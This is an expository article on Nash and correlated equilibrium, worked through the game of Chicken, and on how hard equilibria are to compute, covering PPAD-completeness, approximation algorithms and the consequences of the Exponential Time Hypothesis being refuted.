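# Nash and correlated equilibrium for players who cannot compute their equilibrium strategies

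## What do Nash and correlated equilibrium ask players to compute?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what everyone chooses. Its central idea is equilibrium, a pattern of play in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Economists use equilibria to predict prices and bids, biologists to explain how animals fight over food, and engineers to plan road networks and online markets. The two best-known kinds are Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in his 1950 Princeton thesis, and correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

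Nash and correlated equilibrium define when play is in equilibrium, but not how a player with limited time and memory would find an equilibrium, recognise it or play their part in it. In a large game, any of these can take a lot of computation. Economists, computer scientists and logicians have proposed several other equilibrium concepts for players who cannot do that computation. To judge these proposals, we need to understand what the original definitions require, most of which can be shown with a two-player, two-action game.

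### Chicken and its Nash equilibria

A game consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which attaches a number to every action profile (a list with one action per player). The players choose without seeing each other's choices. In the game of Chicken two drivers head straight for each other, and each can Swerve or Dare. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives it these payoffs, with Row's number first:

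| | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. A best response is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others.

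Row does better to swerve if Column dares (2 against 0) and to dare if Column swerves (7 against 6). So the game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each, one driver dares and the other swerves. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain 1 by daring.

There is one more. Suppose Column swerves with probability $p$. Then Row expects $6p+2(1-p)=2+4p$ from Swerve and $7p$ from Dare. Row has a reason to keep both actions in play only if these are equal, which happens at $p=2/3$. The game is symmetric, so the same goes for Column, and the third equilibrium has both drivers swerving with probability 2/3. Each expects 14/3, about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine. (There are no others: if either driver plays a pure strategy, the other has a single best response, which is also pure.)

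Row's equilibrium probability came from making *Column* indifferent, so Row needs Column's payoffs, not its own, to compute its mixture.

The calculation relies on a test from Nash (1951), *Non-Cooperative Games*, which states that a profile is an equilibrium exactly when every action that a player uses with positive probability is optimal against the others' strategies. Nash also proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. The proof uses a rule that increases each action's weight by the amount, if any, by which its payoff exceeds the player's current average, then rescales each player's weights to sum to 1. If both drivers start by always swerving, switching to Dare would raise a driver's payoff by 1, so the rule gives each action a weight of 0.5. A second application gives Swerve a weight of 0.6, a third gives it about 0.63, and further applications move it towards 2/3.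 A profile that the rule leaves unchanged is an equilibrium, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a profile exists.

But it gives no method for finding one. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the same rule moves nearby play away from the equilibrium.

### Correlated equilibrium and two weaker tests

In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise separately. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an action profile from a joint distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player its own action. The mediator may be a person, a traffic light or any other shared source of chance. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by deviating from its recommended action while the others follow theirs.

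Aumann turns this into a list of linear inequalities. Write $p(j,k)$ for the probability that the mediator recommends $j$ to Row and $k$ to Column, and $u(j,k)$ for Row's payoff. For every recommendation $j$ and every alternative $q$, Row's obedience requires

$$\sum_k p(j,k)\,\bigl[u(j,k)-u(q,k)\bigr]\ \ge\ 0,$$

and Column's obedience requires the matching inequalities with Column's payoffs.

Aumann's example for Chicken puts probability 1/3 on every outcome except the crash. There are two inequalities to check for Row:

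- Told to swerve, and tempted to dare: $\tfrac13(6-7)+\tfrac13(2-0)=\tfrac13$. In conditional terms, Column is equally likely to swerve or dare, so swerving pays 4 and daring 3.5.
- Told to dare, and tempted to swerve: $\tfrac13(7-6)+0\cdot(0-2)=\tfrac13$. Column is certain to swerve, so daring pays 7 and swerving 6.

Both are positive, and Column's are the same by symmetry, so the drivers obey. Each expects $(6+2+7)/3=5$. No lottery over the Nash equilibria can match that, because the two drivers' payoffs add up to 10 here, but only 9 in the pure equilibria and 28/3 in the mixed one. The mediator can raise each driver's expected payoff to 5.25 by recommending Swerve to both half the time and each lopsided outcome a quarter of the time. A driver told to swerve is then indifferent between obeying and disobeying, and any more weight on mutual swerving would give a driver a reason to disobey.

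A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution from which no player gains by committing to one fixed action *before* seeing its recommendation. In Chicken, this weaker condition is equivalent to that of correlated equilibrium because each player has only two actions. Committing to Dare changes a player's action only when the recommendation would have been Swerve, so the player gains exactly what it would by disobeying that recommendation.

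When a player has three actions, a distribution can be a coarse correlated equilibrium without being a correlated equilibrium. Suppose action A gives a player 10 if the opponent goes left and 0 if the opponent goes right, B gives 0 and 10, and C gives 0 and 8. The opponent's payoff never varies. A mediator tosses a coin and recommends either (A, left) or (C, right). The player averages 9 by following the recommendations and at most 5 by always playing the same action, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play C can infer that the opponent will go right, and would get 10 instead of 8 by switching to B.

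The tests can also allow small errors. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. If two drivers each swerve with probability 0.7 instead of 2/3, each has an expected payoff of 4.83. Either driver could raise that to at most 4.9, by daring for certain, so their strategies form an ε-equilibrium for any ε of 0.07 or more. Whether 0.07 is small depends on what the payoffs measure.

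### Four tasks inside the definitions

To reach equilibrium by planning, players must find an equilibrium, agree on the same one, check that their own part is a best response, and carry it out. These tasks can differ enormously in difficulty.

Finding an equilibrium of Chicken took one linear equation. Nash's 1951 paper also solves a simplified three-player poker game with one-card hands and only two kinds of card, high and low. Nash ruled out most of the possible bluffs and calls by hand, then solved simultaneous equations for the four remaining probabilities. One of them is $(21-\sqrt{321})/10$, about 0.308, which no finite string of digits expresses exactly. Nash remarked that for games much more complex than this, analysis "might only be feasible using approximate computational methods". Correlated equilibria look easier to compute, and Aumann called them computationally simpler. The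 obedience inequalities are linear in the unknown probabilities, whereas the Nash conditions multiply different players' unknown probabilities together.

Even players who can find every equilibrium must still agree on which one to play. If each driver in Chicken picks the equilibrium they prefer, both dare and both get 0. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a tie-breaker called risk dominance, which in games of this size selects the equilibrium where the product of the players' losses from deviating is larger. In Chicken, whichever driver swerves, that driver would lose 2 by deviating and the one who dares would lose 1. The products are therefore equal, and risk dominance selects neither equilibrium. A mediator removes this difficulty, but only once the players have agreed on a mediator and a distribution, and Chicken has infinitely many correlated equilibria to choose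 from.

Checking an equilibrium requires few comparisons, but each one can take a lot of computation when there are many players. If Row knows Column's strategy, it compares two expected payoffs. For a correlated equilibrium, there is one comparison for each pair of a recommended action and an alternative, so a player with ten actions has ninety. Computing an expected payoff directly means summing over every combination of the other players' actions, and fifty opponents with two actions each have more than $10^{15}$ combinations.

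To play a mixed strategy, a player needs a source of randomness that the opponent cannot predict. In Chicken an ordinary die is enough, with Row swerving on 1 to 4. The player must also be willing to randomise, and at the mixed equilibrium Row does equally well with either action, so it has no reason of its own to roll the die. As Aumann points out, randomising serves only to keep the other players from deviating. In a correlated equilibrium the player only has to follow the mediator's recommendation, but the mediator must keep the recommendations private. If Row saw that both drivers had been told to swerve, it would dare and get 7.

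### What the players would have to know

Nash's thesis argues that players can arrive at equilibrium by reasoning, in a passage that Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) quote at length in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. A rational prediction of play should be unique, the players should "be able to deduce and make use of it", and knowing it should not lead them to act against it. Only a Nash equilibrium meets these conditions. The argument works only if the players can make this deduction and the game has a unique answer, which Chicken lacks. Aumann raised a different worry, that the reasoning will sound to many like "a plain old circular argument", because Row plays its part only if it expects Column to do the same, which makes sense only if Column expects Row to, and so on.

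*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives conditions on players' knowledge that are sufficient for Nash equilibrium. It starts from the nearly trivial observation that if every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others are choosing, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. For mixed strategies, each player picks a definite action instead of randomizing, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about that action, which the paper calls a conjecture. In a two-player game, if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

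The proof is short, and Chicken shows how it works. Suppose Row believes that Column will swerve with probability 0.9. Row's expected payoff is then 6.3 from daring and 5.6 from swerving. Column knows Row's belief, payoffs and rationality, so Column is certain that Row will dare, and a rational Column swerves. But Row knows the same things about Column, so Row cannot still think that Column might dare. If each player instead believes that the other will swerve with probability 2/3, their beliefs are consistent, because both actions are optimal for each player. The beliefs that match the two pure equilibria are also consistent.

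With three or more players, the conditions are much stronger. The players need a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Aumann and Brandenburger give examples in which knowledge of conjectures to any finite depth is not enough. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they allow that players may blunder into an equilibrium without anyone knowing much. They also admit that knowing someone else's conjecture is a strong assumption. Their example of such knowledge is a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain.

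Correlated equilibrium requires players to know less than Nash equilibrium does. In Aumann's 1987 theorem, each possible state of the world specifies everything relevant, including what every player does. Each player can tell some states apart and not others. If the players share a prior over the states, and in every state each player's action maximises its expected payoff given its information, then the overall distribution of actions is a correlated equilibrium. No player has to know another's conjecture, and there is no mediator. In Chicken, suppose there are three equally likely states, one for each outcome except the crash, and each driver observes only its own action. This produces the equilibrium in which each driver's expected payoff is 5, with private information replacing the mediator.

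The proof takes less than a dozen lines and depends mainly on the assumption of a shared prior, which Hédoin (2016) calls controversial in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*. Aumann defends the assumption by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Very little follows without it. Aumann gives an example of a zero-sum game in which both players expect to win 3.

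Both results assume unlimited inference through their definitions of "know" and "rational". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) sets out the standard models, in which a player knows an event if it holds in every state the player cannot rule out. A player who knows something therefore also knows all its logical consequences, however long the derivation. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, so in such a model anyone who knows the rules also knows whether White can.

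Players also know exactly what they know and what they do not. In Aumann and Brandenburger's version, a player's "type" encodes an infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. A rational player picks an action that exactly maximises expected payoff, and doing so takes no time or effort.

Aumann and Brandenburger present their framework as a language for the analyst to describe what players do and believe, not as a picture of how players think. On that reading, the complaint about inference doesn't apply to their theorems, but the theorems no longer explain how players reach equilibrium.

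### Equilibrium as a resting point

The usual reply is that nobody has to compute anything, because an equilibrium is where evolution, imitation or habit settles. Nash's thesis already contains this idea, under the name "mass action". Each role in the game has a large population, whose members meet at random and learn from experience which actions do well. They need not know the whole game or reason about it. If the frequencies of the actions are steady, and people use only the actions that do best, then the frequencies form a Nash equilibrium. The mixture describes the population, so each member can play a pure strategy.

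Where play settles in Chicken depends on whether the drivers come from one population or two. If all drivers belong to one population and actions that earn more than average spread, the share who swerve returns to 2/3, because daring has the higher payoff above that share and swerving has the higher payoff below it. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* works through Hawk-Dove, a similar game with slightly different payoffs, in which the population settles at one half. With two populations, where Row drivers meet only Column drivers, the mixed equilibrium is unstable. If slightly too many Columns swerve, Rows do better to dare, which gives Columns more reason to swerve, and play moves to a pure equilibrium.

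A state can also be stationary without being a Nash equilibrium. In the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, the economist Jörgen Weibull explained that every stationary state is a Nash equilibrium if people sometimes try better actions that nobody is using yet. This need not hold if people only copy one another. If everyone swerves, there is no daring player to copy, so everyone keeps swerving even though daring would give a higher payoff. For a broad class of copying processes, Weibull proved that a state is a Nash equilibrium if it is stable against small disturbances, or if play converges to it from a start in which every action is present.

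Such theorems apply only if play settles down. At the same seminar, Selten said that natural selection must arrive at a Nash equilibrium "if it converges at all". Sometimes it does not converge. For example, male side-blotched lizards come in three types that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, and their proportions cycle.

So anyone who relies on this defence has to show that the process converges in the particular game, from plausible starting points. They also have to show that it converges within the players' lifetimes and before the game changes. This time limit makes computation relevant again, and stating it precisely requires some vocabulary from computer science.

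### Measuring the difficulty of a computation

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols, one at a time, on an endless tape. It can run any program that an ordinary computer can, without being enormously slower, so theorists use it to count steps. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length. Theorists usually treat such algorithms as feasible. For an input of length $n = 100$, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps takes a million, while one that takes $2^n$ steps takes about $10^{30}$.

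Theorists use reductions to compare the difficulty of problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation of any instance of A into an instance of B whose solution yields a solution to the original instance. If B has a fast algorithm, then so does A, so if A has no fast algorithm, B has none either. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class.

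The best-known class is NP, whose problems have solutions that are quick to check. Nobody has proved that any problem in NP lacks a polynomial-time algorithm, so hardness results of this kind show only that a problem is difficult if anything in the class is. They also concern families of games of growing size, so a single game such as Chicken is never hard in this sense. "The length of the input" depends on how one writes the game down. A full payoff table for fifty players with two actions each has more than $10^{15}$ cells, but a rule of a few lines might describe the same game. Game theorists call a game written in the shorter form succinct.

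The resting-point defence runs into difficulty if equilibria are hard to compute. Suppose that in every game a population settled into equilibrium after a polynomial number of simple steps that a computer could imitate. Simulating the population would then be a polynomial-time algorithm for finding equilibria, so if no such algorithm exists, no such population does either. The computer scientist Constantinos Daskalakis, who with Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for a class called PPAD, drew this conclusion in an interview with Freiberger (2018), *Elusive equilibria*. He said that if Nash equilibrium is intractable, "all bets are off" as to whether the players will ever get there.

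## How hard is it to find a Nash equilibrium?

Daskalakis's doubt about whether players ever reach equilibrium rests on a theorem about PPAD, a class of problems that Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. Every problem in the class has a solution, and a proposed solution is easy to check. But the proof that a solution exists works by following a path that may be extremely long.

### The end-of-line problem

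Take a graph with $2^m$ vertices, one for each string of $m$ bits, and arrows between some of them. Each vertex has at most one arrow in and at most one out, so the graph can contain only lines, loops and isolated points. The graph is too large to write down when $m=100$, so the input is two small circuits, $S$ and $P$, which compute a proposed successor and a proposed predecessor for any vertex. There is an arrow from $u$ to $v$ when $S(u)=v$ and $P(v)=u$. The all-zeros vertex has an arrow out and none in, so it starts a line. The task is to find any other vertex where a line starts or stops.

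With $m=3$ the vertices are the numbers 0 to 7, and the arrows might be 0→5→3→6, 1→4, and a loop between 2 and 7. Following the line from 0 leads to 6, which is a solution, as are 1 and 4.

The line from 0 must end, because there are finitely many vertices and the line can't return to one it has already visited. Returning would require an extra arrow into that vertex. But the line may have nearly $2^m$ steps, about $10^{30}$ for $m=100$, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) cites proofs that an algorithm needs exponentially many steps if it only runs the circuits and doesn't use their internal structure.

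PPAD consists of the problems that reduce to this one.

### Walking to an equilibrium

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD because of an algorithm that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964. The algorithm relies on Nash's test, which checks that players use only actions that are best responses. Say that an action *passes* if its player never uses it or if it is a best response to the other player's strategy. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action passes.

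The walk starts from an artificial point at which neither player has put probability on anything, so that all actions pass trivially. It then drops the requirement for one action. In Chicken, let that be Row's Swerve:

1. Row puts all its weight on Swerve. Column's best response to that is Dare, which now passes on both grounds, because Column is not playing it yet.
2. One ground is enough, so Column can start playing Dare. Row's best response to Dare is Swerve, so Row's Swerve passes again, and the walk has reached the equilibrium where Row swerves and Column dares.

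At each intermediate stop, exactly one action meets both conditions. Dropping one condition leads to the next stop and dropping the other leads to the previous one, so the stops form paths and loops.

The same rule also applies from the opposite pure equilibrium, where Row dares and Column swerves. Row moves weight towards Swerve until Column is indifferent, then Column moves weight towards Dare until Row is indifferent, and the walk ends at the mixed equilibrium. Chicken therefore has two lines with four ends, namely the artificial point and the three equilibria. (The same counting shows that every two-player game without ties of a certain kind has an odd number of equilibria.)

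To complete the reduction, we need to give each line a direction. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* how the sign of a determinant determines this direction, and how linear algebra finds a stop's neighbours in polynomial time. The number of stops can still be exponential.

With three or more players, the equilibrium probabilities can be irrational, as in Nash's poker game, so an algorithm can't always write them exactly as fractions. For those games, the PPAD results are about finding an ε-equilibrium with a very small ε.

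### Turning a line into a game

Membership in PPAD shows only that finding an equilibrium is no harder than finding an end of a line. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the converse in 2005, first for games with four players. They showed how to turn any end-of-line instance into a game and recover an end from any equilibrium of that game.

The proof begins by turning the line into a continuous function whose fixed points lie at the ends. Daskalakis and his co-authors worked in a cube, but Kontogiannis and colleagues use a large square. They place vertex $u$ at the point $(3u,3u)$ and draw the arrow from $u$ to $v$ as two straight segments, across and then up or down. Where two lines cross, they reconnect the pieces without creating or removing any ends. Then they assign every point of a fine grid one of three directions to push. Points on a line get one direction, points immediately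 to its left get another, and nearly everything else gets the third. The three pushes add up to zero, so between grid points they cancel only where all three meet, which happens only at the ends other than the given one.

A game then has to compute this function. The trick is to let a player's probability of choosing action 1 stand for a number between 0 and 1, and to set payoffs so that equilibrium forces the right arithmetic. To copy a number $x$ from player X to player Y, add a mediator W:

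- W gets 1 for choosing action 0 if X chooses 1, and gets 1 for choosing action 1 if Y chooses 1.
- Y gets 1 for choosing the opposite of what W chooses.

Let $y$ be Y's probability of choosing 1. Then $y=x$ in every equilibrium. If $y$ were larger than $x$, W would always choose 1, so Y would always choose 0 and $y$ would be 0, which cannot be larger than $x$. If $y$ were smaller than $x$, W would always choose 0, so Y would always choose 1 and $y$ would be 1, which cannot be smaller than $x$. With other payoffs for W, the players can perform addition, halving and comparison, and a large enough network of such players can compute the function and feed its output back in as the input.

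That game has many players, each affecting only a few others, and the last stage merges them. In the copying device, X and Y interact only with W, so one player can act for all the number-carriers and another for all the mediators. Each merged player chooses which small player to act for and which of that small player's actions to take. A high-stakes side game, resembling matching pennies, makes both merged players act for each of their small players with almost equal probability. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng reduced the number of players to two within months of the four-player proof. With Shang-Hua Teng, they then showed that the problem stays PPAD-complete even when ε is as large as one over some fixed power of the number of actions.

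So a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player equilibria would solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists.

### Choosing among equilibria

NP-hardness, the more familiar evidence of difficulty, doesn't suit a problem that always has a solution. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a logical formula. Nimrod Megiddo and Papadimitriou observed that if SAT could be reduced to finding an equilibrium, any equilibrium of the game built from an unsatisfiable formula would be a short, quickly checkable proof that the formula has no solution. Most theorists think some unsatisfiable formulas have no such proof.

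The obstacle disappears once the players want a particular kind of equilibrium, since there may be none. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least some stated payoff. (The corresponding question for correlated equilibrium is easy.)

A later construction by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns a formula with $n$ variables into a game in which each player can pass, name a literal (a variable or its negation), or name a clause. If both pass, they get almost nothing, but neither gains by changing alone, so this equilibrium is easy to find. If both name literals that do not contradict each other, each gets $n-1$. A player who names a clause against a literal gets 0 if the literal is in that clause and $n$ otherwise.

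Suppose the players randomise evenly over the $n$ literals that some assignment makes true. If the assignment satisfies every clause, naming a clause gives an expected payoff of at most $n\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}=n-1$, which is no improvement. If the assignment leaves a clause unsatisfied, naming that clause gives $n$, so the strategies are not an equilibrium. Further actions let players punish anyone who leaves out a variable. The good equilibria therefore correspond to solutions of the formula, and finding one requires solving SAT, even though it is easy to find some equilibrium of this game.

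Other selection rules are less demanding. The equilibria at the forward ends of Lemke–Howson lines have "index +1", and in Chicken these are the two pure ones. For a broad class of adjustment processes, an isolated equilibrium can attract all nearby play only if it has index +1. Kontogiannis and colleagues proved that finding an index +1 equilibrium is complete for PPADS, the version of PPAD in which only a place where a line stops counts as a solution. PPADS contains PPAD, but nobody knows a reduction from PPADS to PPAD.

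### Approximate equilibria by sampling

Perhaps players only need to get close to an equilibrium. From here on, payoffs run from 0 to 1, so ε is a fraction of the payoff range.

Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game has a simple approximate equilibrium. Their proof starts with an exact equilibrium, which exists by Nash's theorem. It draws $k$ actions at random from each player's strategy, and each player's new strategy is to choose evenly from their own list of draws. If $k$ is large, each action earns about as much against the opponent's new strategy as against the original one. Every action on a player's list was originally a best response, so if no action's payoff changes by more than $\varepsilon/2$, every listed action is now at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best available. The new strategies then form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

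A standard bound on sampling error gives a probability of at most $2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$ that any one action's payoff is off by more than $\varepsilon/2$. With $N$ actions per player there are $2N$ payoffs to control, so good lists must exist whenever

$$k>\frac{2\ln(4N)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

An algorithm doesn't need to know the original equilibrium, because it can check every pair of lists of length $k$. This takes about $N^{O(\log N/\varepsilon^2)}$ steps. For fixed ε, this running time is quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of $N$ but far more slowly than $2^N$.

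For $N=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula requires 1,659 draws. This is more than the number of actions, so the bound doesn't show that the players can ignore any actions. Each player has about $10^{762}$ possible lists of draws, even if order doesn't matter. It would be quicker to guess which actions each player uses and solve linear inequalities for the probabilities, since there are only about $10^{301}$ possible sets of actions per player.

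The bound becomes informative in much larger games. With a million actions it requires 3,041 draws, so each player needs only about 0.3% of its actions and could carry out the strategy by picking one of 3,041 slips from a hat. The bound limits how complicated a strategy has to be, but it doesn't help anyone find the strategy.

### What polynomial time can guarantee

In 2006, Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou found a short polynomial-time method for $\varepsilon=0.5$. The method starts with any action for Row, finds Column's best response to it, and then finds Row's best response to that. Column always plays its action, and Row plays each of its two actions half the time. Row is playing a best response at least half the time, and Column is facing the action it responded to at least half the time, so neither can gain more than 0.5 by switching. The method reaches this bound in matching pennies,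 where Row tosses a fair coin while Column always plays the same side, so Row wins half the time but could win every time.

Progress since then has been slow. The best guarantee fell to 0.382, then 0.364, then 0.3393 in 2008, where it stayed for fifteen years until three researchers reached 1/3. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.30954. Its algorithm adjusts both players' strategies to reduce the larger of their possible gains. When no small adjustment helps, it mixes the strategies with others computed along the way. OpenAI's Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof. *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026) reports a further improvement to 0.30919. For symmetric games, where the players have the same actions and interchangeable roles, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for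 Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) reaches about 0.293.

These are worst-case guarantees, and they are loose descriptions of equilibrium. Payoffs in Chicken run from 0 to 7, so an ε of 0.31 lets a driver pass up a gain of almost 2.2. Both drivers swerving for certain therefore counts as an approximate equilibrium, since each would gain only 1 by daring.

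Approximation guarantees get weaker as the number of players grows. A standard trick extends an algorithm from $r$ players to $r+1$, but weakens its guarantee from $\alpha$ to $1/(2-\alpha)$. Repeating it up to $m$ players gives a guarantee of $1-1/m$, so with ten players somebody might still gain 0.9 by deviating. Tang and colleagues improved this to about $1-1.5867/m$ when $m$ is large enough, which still approaches 1 as $m$ grows.

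### How far the guarantees can go

Rubinstein proved that, if PPAD-ETH is true, polynomial-time algorithms cannot make ε arbitrarily small, even for two players. PPAD-ETH is the hypothesis that the end-of-line problem takes time $2^{n}$, up to polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, where $n$ is the size of the two circuits. Under it, there is some constant ε for which finding an ε-equilibrium takes about $N^{\log N}$ steps, which nearly matches the running time of the sampling algorithm.

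The proof turns an end-of-line instance of size $n$ into a game with about $2^{\sqrt n}$ actions per player. A polynomial-time algorithm for such games would therefore solve the original instance in $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$ steps, which PPAD-ETH rules out. In outline, Alice's strategy encodes a point $a$, Bob's encodes a point $b$, and a function $f$ has its fixed points at the ends of lines. Alice's payoffs reward her for matching $b$, and Bob's reward him for matching $f(a)$, so both succeed only when $a=b=f(a)$. These payoffs are hard to construct because each entry in the payoff table depends on only one of Alice's actions, whereas $f(a)$ depends on her whole strategy. To make each piece of $f(a)$ computable from a small part of $a$, Rubinstein used error-correcting codes and proofs that a checker can verify by reading a few random places.

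The theorem gives no useful value for the constant. For two players, everything between it and 0.309 remains open.

With more players the limits are much stricter. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, proved that for every fixed ε below 1 there is a number of players at which finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time, again under PPAD-ETH. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a 0.99-equilibrium in every game with that many players. They turn a hard two-player game into a larger one with payoffs of 0 and 1, where the average payoff is close to 0 whatever the players do. If the players' strategies do not reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, every player has a deviation that would give them a payoff of nearly 1. So any profile in which nobody can gain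 more than 0.99 must reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed, implies that finding an equilibrium remains hard even if we ignore a few players. Its original form concerns networks of arithmetic gates, like the copying device. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) states it as follows: for some fixed error and some fixed fraction, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but that fraction of the gates to within that error. The name comes from the PCP theorem for NP, which shows that satisfying nearly all of a problem's constraints can be as hard as satisfying all of them.

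OpenAI proved the conjecture in September 2026, including its requirement that the size of the translated problem grow only slightly faster than in proportion to the end-of-line instance. This implies that it is PPAD-hard to find strategies in which all but a small fixed fraction of a game's players are nearly best-responding, even if each player has two actions and interacts with only three others. So it is also hard in general to compute a prediction that only requires almost everyone to be almost in equilibrium.

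The proof also strengthens results that had assumed the conjecture. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) derived one such result from the conjecture and PPAD-ETH: the $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the sampling algorithm's exponent is nearly unavoidable as ε shrinks. That result now needs only PPAD-ETH.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

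PPAD-ETH takes its name from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which every clause has at most three literals, and asserts that solving it takes $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c>0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it, and Anthropic released its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

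$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The new algorithm also applies to the end-of-line problem, because a 3-SAT formula can express "this vertex is an end" using a number of variables proportional to the number of gates in the circuits. But it reduces the exponent only by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}/\log\log n$. For a million variables, with logarithms to base 2, that factor is 1.03, before counting the constant hidden in the $O$. PPAD-ETH, the premise of Rubinstein's theorem, already allows for polylogarithmic savings in the exponent, so the refutation does not directly contradict it, as Deng and colleagues note.

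The refutation of ETH did remove the stated premise of one result, which concerns approximate equilibria with a high total payoff. *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium* (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, 2014) proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such equilibria would solve SAT in about $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. In 2014 this was evidence that no such algorithm exists, because the algorithm would refute ETH. Now that ETH is known to be false, refuting it is no longer a reason for doubt.

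But the reduction still works, and no known 3-SAT algorithm comes close to running in $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps. For 10,000 variables that would be $2^{100}$ steps, whereas the new algorithm's formula, with the hidden constant set to 1, gives no saving over $2^{10{,}000}$. A hypothesis weaker than ETH is consistent with the October algorithms and still rules out one that takes about $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed it in 1990, and Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recommend going back to it. It is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm running in $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$ steps for any constant $\delta>0$. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm finds good approximate equilibria in games with $N$ actions in $N^{(\log N)^{1-\delta}}$ steps, for any $\delta>0$, which is almost the bound that ETH gave.

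If P and NP differ, Gilboa and Zemel's theorem about exact equilibria implies that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, without assuming ETH.

### The laptop and the market

The computer scientist Kamal Jain concluded that if your laptop can't find the equilibrium, the market can't either. If traders could reach it quickly, a computer could find it quickly by simulating them. Daskalakis's doubt rests on the same reasoning.

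Finding an equilibrium can remain hard even for a market with far more computing power than a laptop. A billion traders, each as fast as a laptop, can together do at most a billion times as much work as one laptop, or about $2^{30}$ times. If the best method takes $2^m$ steps, the market can therefore handle an $m$ only about 30 larger than the laptop can.

The argument is weakest when it moves from games in general to the games that people play. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) states that if PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, then every polynomial-time algorithm fails to find a sufficiently accurate equilibrium in infinitely many two-player games. Those could all be games that nobody plays. The proofs construct payoff tables that encode circuits and side games, and people don't design real markets that way.

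Some evidence suggests that ordinary games are easier. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved in 2005 that if the payoffs are random, a simple search usually finds an equilibrium quickly, because there is usually one in which each player uses only a few actions. Ryan Porter, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham tried a similar search on a standard collection of game families from the research literature, and it did well on most of them. Similarly, SAT is NP-complete, yet programs solve many large practical instances. Fortnow predicts that the October algorithm will never beat the standard method those programs use (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

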